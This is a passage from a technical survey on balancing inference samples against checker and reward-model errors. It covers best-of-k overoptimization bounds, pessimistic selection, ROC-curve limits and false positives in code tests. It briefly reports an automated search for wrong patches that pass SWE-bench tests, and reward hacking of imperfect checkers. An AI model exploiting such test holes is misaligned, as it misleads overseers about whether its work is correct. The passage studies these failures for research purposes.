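which is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers' distribution is from the model's ordinary one. The gain in true reward over a single sample was close to $d(a - bd)$, which rises to a peak at d = a/2b and then falls.

The coefficients a and b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and planning in advance requires that kind of regularity. But d grows so slowly with k that a small error in a/b changes the best k a lot. A peak at d = 2 means about 147 samples, while a peak at d = 2.2 means about 343. The law is also a curve fitted to one artificial set-up, so it can't guarantee anything about a new model and a new reward model.

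### Bounds for best-of-k

Huang and colleagues prove such guarantees for a single prompt. They use two numbers, and the first is the mean squared reward error ε², averaged over the trained model's own answers. (In this section ε is the square root of that average.)

The second is the coverage coefficient, which compares the trained model with a better way of answering the prompt, π*, that the developer would like to match:

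$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the trained model writes the answer y. (C is not the compute budget in this section.) If π* always gives one particular answer, and the model writes that answer once in 20 draws, then C = 20. C is also 20 if π* draws from the model's correct answers in their usual proportions and those make up 5% of its output. A high C means the model rarely writes the answers the developer hopes to select.

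The regret is the average true reward of π* minus that of the selected answer. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and k is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, best-of-k satisfies

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{k} + \varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

The sign ≲ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. The term in C/k accounts for the chance that none of the samples is as good as an answer from π*, and it shrinks as k grows.

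The $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ term is the loss from overoptimization. Suppose the model writes some bad answer once in k draws on average, and the reward model overrates it by Δ. This answer adds Δ²/k to the mean squared error, so Δ can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ without pushing that error above ε². Best-of-k will include the answer in its samples about 63% of the time and return it if it has the top score. With ε = 0.01, the reward model could overrate a one-in-100 answer by 0.1 and a one-in-10,000 answer by 1, which is the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

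Making the two terms equal gives the best k, up to a constant, and the regret at that k:

$$k \approx \left(\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim \big(R_{\max}\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-k can't have a much better guarantee. For any ε up to 1/4 and any k above a constant, there is a case with a small C in which the regret is at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, ignoring logarithms. For every k there is also a case with a bounded C in which the regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. A developer who knows only C and ε therefore can't choose a k that guarantees a regret below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The hard case can differ from one k to the next, so the result doesn't show that every k fails on the same prompt.

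Other selection methods might do better. For any method that samples and scores answers, the corresponding lower bound is $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is ten times as large as ε.

Best-of-k reaches the faster rate under a stricter condition, which involves the uniform coverage coefficient, $C_\infty$. This is the largest value of the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all answers, whereas C is an average of that ratio. With $k \approx C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}$. If answers are either right or wrong and π* samples correct answers in the same proportions as the model, the ratio is the same for every correct answer, and both coefficients equal 1/p, where p is the model's solve rate. When quality comes in degrees, $C_\infty$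 can be exponentially larger than C.

### How training changes the best k

This example uses C = 20, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, and sets every constant that the theorem does not specify to one. The general formula then gives a best k of 439. The table shows the best k if training halves the coverage coefficient, for three possible reward errors on the new model's answers.

| Coverage coefficient | Reward error ε | Best k | Bound on the regret |
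|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 439 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 277 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 156 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 482 | 0.22 |

If the reward error stays the same, the best k falls by 37% and the bound by 21%. If the new model's mistakes are harder for the reward model to detect and ε doubles, the best k falls by 64%, and the guarantee gets worse even though the model writes good answers twice as often. If ε halves, the best k rises. So a developer who could forecast the coverage coefficient exactly still wouldn't know whether to plan for more or fewer samples.

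For right-or-wrong answers, the stricter condition holds and the best k is proportional to C. With ε fixed at 0.01, halving C lowers the best k from 92 to 46.

These values of k are only rough guides because of the missing constants. The formula makes the two terms equal, but their sum is smallest when k is about 59% higher. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that raises k to 439, the value the formula gave for C = 20. A developer could use the theorem to predict how k should change, but not to set k itself. Huang and colleagues add that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, so the bounds may be too pessimistic for many real tasks.

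### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-k, k determines both how many answers the system considers and how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls how cautiously the system treats high scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw k answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of $\max\{(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta,\ 0\}$ over the k answers is one, where $\hat r$ is an answer's score.
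3. Give each answer the weight $w = \max\{(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta,\ 0\}$. Answers below the cut-off get zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through a set of k answers one at a time and accept each with probability w/M, where $M = (R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$ is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted answer, or one further random draw if the system accepts none.

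In theory step 4 uses fresh samples, but in their experiments Huang and colleagues reuse those from step 1.

Suppose the model writes four answers equally often, their scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 0.2. The cut-off is 0.5, and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, so the system returns the top answer about 63% of the time and the next one about 37%. At β = 0.5 it can return any of the four, and at β = 0.01 it returns only the top answer, as in best-of-4.

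The weights limit the damage from a rare, overrated answer, because selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most M. If β = 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, M is at most 11. An answer that the model writes once in a million draws then has at most about an 11-in-a-million chance of being selected, however large k is. If that answer had the top score, best-of-k with a million draws would return it 63% of the time.

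Once k exceeds roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times a logarithm, the regret satisfies

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The bound doesn't contain k, so drawing more samples can't worsen it. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. It applies only to the guarantee, so a system that does better than the bound at a moderate k can still lose some of that advantage as k grows.

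The best setting is $\beta \approx \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, at which the regret matches the general lower bound up to a constant. As with best-of-k, the developer has to know the reward error $\varepsilon$ and the coverage coefficient $C$ to choose it. Misestimating $\varepsilon$ by a factor of three in either direction raises the regret bound by 44%. An underestimate makes $\beta$ too small, so the method behaves more like best-of-k.

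This method can also use many more samples. With C = 20, ε = 0.01 and all constants again set to one, it needs about 4,800 samples to guarantee a regret of 0.13. Best-of-k uses 439 samples, with a regret bound of 0.42. Some of the method's sampling is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any sampling method needs about 1/ε samples to reduce regret to the order of ε.

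### The comparison on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-k with the pessimistic method on GSM8K, using four reward models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They generated 20,000 answers per question and simulated each method by resampling from these. With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-k clearly overoptimized. As k grew, its accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the answers it returned stayed high. The pessimistic method's accuracy, with a tuned β, kept rising.

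The table shows their results for answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with k = 8,192. Each number is the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best-of-k | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

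With OASST, pessimism turned a real loss into no clear change, so the 8,192 samples still achieved almost nothing. It made little difference with the two larger reward models.

The comparison favors the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues tuned β for it but fixed k for best-of-k. It shows what happens when a developer has planned for far too many samples, but not which method is better when both are well tuned. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, and in that case a well-chosen k is already close to optimal.

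### Changing the assumptions

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, get a strong guarantee with far fewer samples by assuming that each question has a single best answer. Their system may submit several answers, m, and the best one counts. It draws k samples, discards every answer that doesn't recur often enough, and submits the m remaining answers with the highest rewards. With k of about C, up to logarithms, the regret is at most on the order of

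$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon^2}{m}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the best answer. They also prove a matching lower bound. With C = 20, ε = 0.01 and one submission, and with constants and logarithms left out, that means about 20 samples and a regret of at most 0.09.

The frequency filter removes rare answers that the reward model overrates, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as k grows. Best-of-k has no such filter, and in this setting its worst-case regret grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/m}$ until it reaches a constant. Majority voting can fail even with an exact reward model. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and three wrong answers 30% of the time each, a vote over many samples will almost never return the right one. Weighting the votes by reward doesn't always help, because a mediocre answer can be common enough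 to get a higher weighted total than the best one.

The filter works only when the same answer recurs across samples, as in math problems with a final number, so it doesn't work for essays. It must also keep the correct answer. The model writes that answer with probability 1/C, where C is the coverage coefficient, so a developer needs a rough idea of C to choose a safe cut-off.

A 2026 re-examination reverses the verdict on best-of-k for tasks where quality comes in degrees. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-k with a well-chosen k is optimal. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper with Huang. The new result doesn't contradict the old theorem, because it changes two definitions:

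- Success is the win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats an ordinary answer from the model, with ties counting half. Huang and colleagues used the average true reward.
- The reward model's error is how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues used the squared gap between scores.

Sriraman and Block argue that these definitions fit practice better, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes the squared error but not the answers that best-of-k returns. When each answer is either right or wrong, the win rate and the average reward are equivalent up to a constant, and both papers find a tuned best-of-k optimal.

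They also point out that tuned best-of-k mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in Huang and colleagues' experiments, either getting better results or using fewer samples. By their measure of success, the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than a regularized variant of best-of-k that they propose.

The new definitions don't remove overoptimization. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but the reward model ranks it above everything else. The reward model then gets only about 0.2% of pairs wrong. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. The proposed variant prevents this by penalizing answers that are too unlikely under the model. A developer who uses ordinary best-of-k still has to find the right k for the trained model.

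### Why results at low k don't determine results at high k

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer cannot, in general, find that k by drawing a few samples and extending the curve, even when the model, checker and question are fixed.

Their argument uses the checker's ROC curve. A checker that scores answers can accept every answer above some threshold. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers the checker accepts, T, against the false-positive rate, F. Lowering the threshold moves the point on the curve from near the origin toward the top right corner, where the checker accepts everything.

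Best-of-k returns a wrong answer if a wrong answer gets the highest score. Any of the k samples could be that answer, each is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other k − 1 must all score lower. Averaging over the wrong answer's possible scores gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\,k\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{k-1}\,dF,$$

$$\psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F)).$$

Here ψ is the chance that a random sample scores below the threshold. The formula is exact and depends only on k, the solve rate p and the curve.

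At k = 2, accuracy exceeds p by p(1−p)(2A−1), where A is the area under the whole curve. As k grows, the integral depends more and more on the part of the curve near the origin. If the curve starts at zero with slope s, the precision ceiling satisfies

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = s\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If some right answers score above every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%. Two checkers can therefore have the same area, and so the same accuracy at k = 2, but very different ceilings.

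The following example, with numbers calculated from the formula above rather than taken from the paper, shows how little the checkers have to differ. Suppose the model solves a question 20% of the time, and three checkers give the same scores to all but the highest-scoring 0.16% of answers, half of which are right. Within that group, one checker mixes the right and wrong answers evenly, one ranks the right answers first, and one ranks the wrong answers first.

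| Samples | Evenly mixed | Right answers first | Wrong answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At k = 100, a developer would need tens of thousands of trials on this one question to tell the last two checkers apart, even though at k = 10,000 one is almost always right and the other is almost always wrong.

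Dorner and colleagues prove the general version. For any checker whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as k grows, and any range of k that a developer has tested, two other checkers match its accuracy over that range as closely as one likes. As k grows further, the accuracy of one approaches 0% and that of the other approaches 100%.

The collapse can't happen if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that the ratio of right to wrong answers never falls as the score rises. Accuracy then never falls as k grows, so overoptimization can occur on right-or-wrong tasks only if the curve isn't concave. Even with a concave curve, though, results at low k don't show how high the accuracy ceiling is.

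The theorem shows only that misleading checkers exist, and they may be rare. It also concerns one question at a time, and averages over many questions might be more regular. Dorner and colleagues leave open which assumptions would make prediction possible. The problem did occur in their experiments, though in a milder form. On one GSM8K question, several checkers gave nearly the same accuracy up to k = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good checkers at low compute but not at higher compute.

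They had more success using the ROC curve itself. For a few questions, they scored 1,000 answers, estimated each checker's curve, and used it to predict accuracy at each k with high precision. This requires labelled answers from the finished model, which can only come from a pilot.

Training can raise the ceiling in this formula by raising the solve rate, whereas in the regression model unlimited sampling gives the same error whichever model writes the answers. If the slope stays at 4 and training raises the solve rate from 20% to 40%, the ceiling rises from 50% to 73%. But training can also change the slope, because the curve describes the checker's performance on this particular model's answers. If the slope fell to 1.5 while the solve rate rose to 40%, the ceiling would stay at 50%. A developer planning in advance would therefore have to forecast both the slope and the solve rate.

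### Drawing until the checker accepts

Instead of fixing k, a system can draw answers until one passes a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a concave curve, this is at least as accurate as best-of-k for the same average number of samples. Both methods have the same accuracy ceiling.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this procedure for a checker that only accepts or rejects answers. Optimal transport finds the way of turning one distribution into another that minimizes a chosen quantity. Here the starting distribution is the model's ordinary output, the target is the best achievable output, and the quantity minimized is the share of answers replaced.

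If nothing limits how far the target may be from the model, the target is always correct and the cost is 1 − p. The system's shortfall from the target is then

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\,J\right), \qquad J = T - F,$$

where q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On average the system draws 1/q answers. With a solve rate of 20%, a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.6 and q = 0.32. The system needs about three draws and is right half the time.

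Mukherjee and colleagues also consider a target with a limit on its coverage coefficient, and find three regimes as that limit rises. While the limit is low, raising it improves the target faster than the system can improve, so the shortfall grows. Once the limit allows a fully correct target, the shortfall may shrink if the checker is accurate enough. It then levels off because the remaining shortfall comes only from the checker's mistakes.

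At that stage, more inference compute helps only if the developer also makes the threshold stricter. The developer can't predict what a stricter threshold would achieve from the values of T and F at the current one, so the extrapolation problem returns.

### Does safe oversampling solve the planning problem?

Even if nobody can know the best k in advance, a developer could plan for more samples than necessary and use Best-of-Majority, the pessimistic method, or the regularized variant by Sriraman and Block. This works well for answer quality, because the extra samples no longer lead to answers worse than the method's guarantee, provided that the developer has set its caution roughly right.

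It doesn't recover the compute. Suppose a developer plans for 5,000 samples per query when 500 would have been enough. At 500 tokens per answer, the 4,500 unnecessary samples per query, over one million queries, use as much compute as training the same model on another 750 billion tokens. For the team in the opening example, that is three quarters of the compute for its second trillion tokens.

Stopping early reduces this waste. Huang and colleagues also ran their method until it accepted an answer, and it needed fewer samples when β was larger. But the developer learns how many samples the system needs only after training, when it is too late to use the saved compute to lengthen the original run. These methods also don't help if the developer reserved too little inference compute, because the system then can't draw enough samples for the guarantee to apply.

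The theorems simplify what a plan has to predict by expressing both regret and sample count in terms of the coverage coefficient $C$ and the reward error $\varepsilon$. With the pessimistic method at its best $\beta$ and enough samples, the remaining regret is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$. A developer could build a formula for the split from these two expressions, but the theorems don't show how $C$ and $\varepsilon$ change with training.

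## Experiments with real checkers

The coverage coefficient and the mean squared reward error are hard to measure for a system in use. How often a model solves a task and how often the checker accepts its wrong answers are easier to measure, and several experiments do so with real test suites, votes and judges.

### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating programs until one passes the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Each has a small set of original tests and a much larger extended set, published later as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests acted as the checker and the extended tests as the true reward, so a false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended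 ones. In one task, a program has to return only the positive numbers in a list. One false positive also converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

The experiments used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. With unlimited attempts, the success rate on a task is the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. For many of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote. A developer who cuts training this far can't make up for it with more sampling.

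Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that the system returned, and did not penalize sampling. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

Later attempts are riskier because tasks differ in difficulty. In a simple model fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard tasks on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Most easy tasks end at the first attempt, so later attempts are mainly on hard tasks. The table shows the results calculated from these parameters.

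| Attempt | Chance that it returns a correct program | Chance that it returns a wrong program | Wrong share of returned programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

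The best number of attempts thus depends on both the application and the model, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why it varied between models. The wrong share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best number was much higher when the penalty was small.

### The precision ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the success rate on one task. Let p be the model's solve rate, τ the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f its false-positive rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the checker accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted sample, and returns nothing when the checker accepts none,

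$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the k samples. The fraction a/s, the precision ceiling, is the share of accepted samples that are correct.

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = 0.285, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = 0.355. The success rate is 66% with k = 4 attempts and 79% with k = 10, and more attempts cannot raise it above about 80%. With a perfect checker, it would be 76% at k = 4 and 97% at k = 10.

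At k = 1 success is 28.5%, slightly below the solve rate, because the checker sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has no other answer to return. This loss can be large in practice. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, filtering a single attempt with a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling formula by Dorner and colleagues also applies here, with τ/f in place of the slope of the ROC curve. If training raises the solve rate from 30% to 50% and the checker's error rates stay the same, the ceiling rises from 80% to 90%. If the false-positive rate also doubles to 20%, the ceiling is 83%. At a false-positive rate of about 23%, the ceiling would be 80%, the same as before the extra training. Even then, the training would save inference compute, because the better model reaches 78%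 with four samples, almost what the weaker model reaches with ten.

False positives matter little when k is small. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most k times the average false-positive rate, compared with a checker that rejects the same correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. At k = 5 and a rate of 0.2%, that is at most one percentage point. A developer with such a checker could use the scaling laws for a perfect checker with little error, as long as the false-positive rate stays that low on the finished model's answers.

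### False positives and better models

The evidence suggests that the false-positive rate often rises as models improve. On HumanEval, Iyengar finds that the original tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the false-positive rate is 0.97. On MBPP, it is 0.95 across ten models. On CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, the false-positive rate also rises with accuracy across the three models tested.

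This result and the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce false positives more often can both be true, because they use different measures. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The example below uses Iyengar's two false-positive rates with invented solve rates, and assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

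| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 10% | 85% |
| Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The stronger model still has the higher ceiling, 95% compared with 88%. However, a developer who measured the weak model's false-positive rate of 1.5% and assumed it would hold for the stronger model would have forecast a ceiling of 99.7%. The share of errors among accepted programs would be about 20 times as high as forecast.

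Part of the measured rise may come from mistakes in the extended tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) checked 2,821 programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed real bugs in only about 48% of them. Such mistakes raise the apparent false-positive rate more for strong models. If the extended tests failed 3% of correct programs and the original tests never accepted a wrong one, the apparent false-positive rate would be 15% for a model with a true solve rate of 85%, but 0.3% for a model with a true solve rate of 10%. The true rise on HumanEval could therefore be much smaller than the measured rise from 1.5% to 31%.

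Reward models show a similar pattern on math problems, where a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution. Iyengar compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from MATH. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often. But the larger model's correct answers also got higher scores. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce.

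Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer best-of-k picks, because best-of-k uses only the ranking. But a system that stops at the first answer above a fixed threshold may stop sooner, and the developer needs labelled answers from the new model to reset the threshold. A test suite that only passes or fails programs has no threshold to reset.

Judges that see no reference answer can deteriorate further. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training, cites a case in which a judge went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers improved, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. With that increase and τ unchanged, a model whose solve rate rose from 30% to 50% would have a slightly lower ceiling than before.

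### Majority votes

A majority vote needs no judge, but its accuracy is also limited. As the number of samples k grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. In Iyengar's MATH example, accuracy therefore stays near 43% even though pass@k reaches 98%. Unlike more samples, more training can raise this limit by changing which answers are most common.

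In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) grouped programs that gave the same outputs on the test inputs and returned one from the largest group. This worked well when the correct programs formed the largest group. Accuracy dropped sharply when they formed the second-largest, and the method couldn't find the correct solution when they ranked third or lower.

The same experiments also varied the strength of the checker, using competition problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solves between 0% and 70% of the time. The checkers were the real tests and simulated ones that rejected none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the wrong programs. Sampling more programs helped mainly when the checker was strong.

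For cases where the checker is weak, Yoshiyama and colleagues propose using compute to train the model on related practice problems before it attempts the target problem. Their system writes these problems and works out the answers by running its own reference programs. The training never uses the target problem's checker. Without any checker, this method raised average success by 35 percentage points. It barely helped on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. On those problems, repeated sampling with a strong checker did slightly better.

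This method's compute is hard to classify as training or inference because the method trains the model but repeats the training for every problem, so its compute grows with the number of queries, as inference compute does. The comparisons scale each method along a different measure of compute, so they don't show which one is best for a fixed amount.

### Repeated verdicts

A developer can also use inference compute to check each answer several times. Iyengar tested this by having eight language models judge answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each verdict came from a randomly chosen judge, and the system accepted an answer if most verdicts were positive. The table compares nine verdicts per answer with one, on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

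| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of wrong answers accepted | up 5% | down 25% |
| Change in the share of correct answers accepted | up 3% | up 7% |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success at k = 4 to 64, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

For a given task, extra verdicts lower the ceiling if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. With a majority vote, the system goes from probably accepting those answers to almost certainly accepting them.

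An example from Iyengar's appendix shows the effect. In it, the judges accept 60% of wrong answers with a probability of 75% each, and the other 40% with a probability of 5% each. They always accept 90% of correct answers and never accept the other 10%. If the model solves a task 40% of the time, the ceiling is 56% with one verdict per answer and 50% with a majority vote over very many verdicts.

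The gain on GPQA appears to justify the extra compute. If a verdict uses as much compute as an answer, 16 answers with nine verdicts each use 160 units. With one verdict per answer, 64 answers use 128 units, but success stayed between 46% and 49% over the range of k that Iyengar reports. Nine verdicts per answer added 3.3 points at k = 16, so they helped about as much as the additional answers, or more.

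The best way to score answers also differed between the two sets. Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak checkers, selected correct answers to 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA its accuracy was about 43%, lower than with a single verdict. A developer who chose a checker based on its math results would therefore have picked the worse one for science.

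### Flaws in current checkers

HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, but newer test suites also accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that passed the tests. It found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. On R2E-Gym, a set of training environments for coding agents, it succeeded on at least 25%.

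These figures give the share of tasks with a hole that a determined search can find, not the false-positive rate. A model trying to solve the task may rarely write a patch that exploits one. But repeated sampling is also a search for a patch that passes, so the holes matter more at large k. According to Zhang, the same audit found inflated pass rates on the vulnerable tasks across 134 public submissions.

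Replacing the tests automatically can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. When a language model wrote new tests in the same audit, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch. Rule-based math checkers also tend to reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but that on average the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers, and 35–58% on general science questions.

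Under the success formula, false negatives and false positives affect the budget differently. A checker that rejects half of all correct answers but never accepts a wrong one still has a ceiling of 100%, though the developer has to draw about twice as many samples for the same success rate if the solve rate is low. False positives lower the ceiling, and more sampling can't raise it. The formula assumes that rejections are independent between samples. If a checker always rejects a certain notation and the model always uses it, more samples won't help either.

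### Random errors in training

A checker can also supply the reward during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each training question, and the checker scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. Errors in the checker therefore affect what the model learns as well as which answer the system selects.

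*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts when more training makes up for a checker's random errors. The prediction again depends on Youden's index, J, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the checker rejects). In the theory, when J is above zero, errors mainly slow learning and don't change the final result. When J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and when J is below zero, training makes it worse.

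Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more compute closes the gap in practice. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, using 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per question. They flipped the checker's correct verdicts at random, varying the false positive and false negative rates independently from 0% to 50%. They used the exact checker for the final tests.

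More rollouts helped at every error rate but did not fully make up for the accuracy lost to checker errors. In the fitted equation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. Error rates of 40% in both directions lower accuracy by about 18 points, so going from 8 to 32 rollouts recovers less than half of the loss. If the trend continued, full recovery would take about 36 times as many rollouts.

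The equation has no term linking the error rates to the number of rollouts, so it treats the gap as constant and can't show whether more compute shrinks it. An additional experiment suggests that compute can replace some accuracy in the checker, but that this takes much more compute. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors in both directions than with 4 rollouts and no errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, with one run per setting. Accuracy took longer to level off at high error rates, so the results don't rule out the theory's prediction for much longer training.

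They conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their equations don't support this. For the larger model, the equation predicts that a false-positive rate of 30% alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points, and a false-negative rate of 27% alone by 7.9. The difference is too small to interpret with one run per setting, and the predicted gains may only mean that a quadratic curve fits the data poorly. For the smaller model, the equation for final accuracy gives the opposite order, with false positives at 30% lowering accuracy by 6 points and false negatives at the same rate lowering it by 2.

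Other experiments don't settle whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In the coding experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, as Gupta and Joshi report them, the score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also trained models on code and found no general preference between the two kinds of error. Its peak reward was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%.

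Random errors in the reward also harm some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. So a developer who knew the checker's error rates would still not know how much training compute they would waste.

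### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

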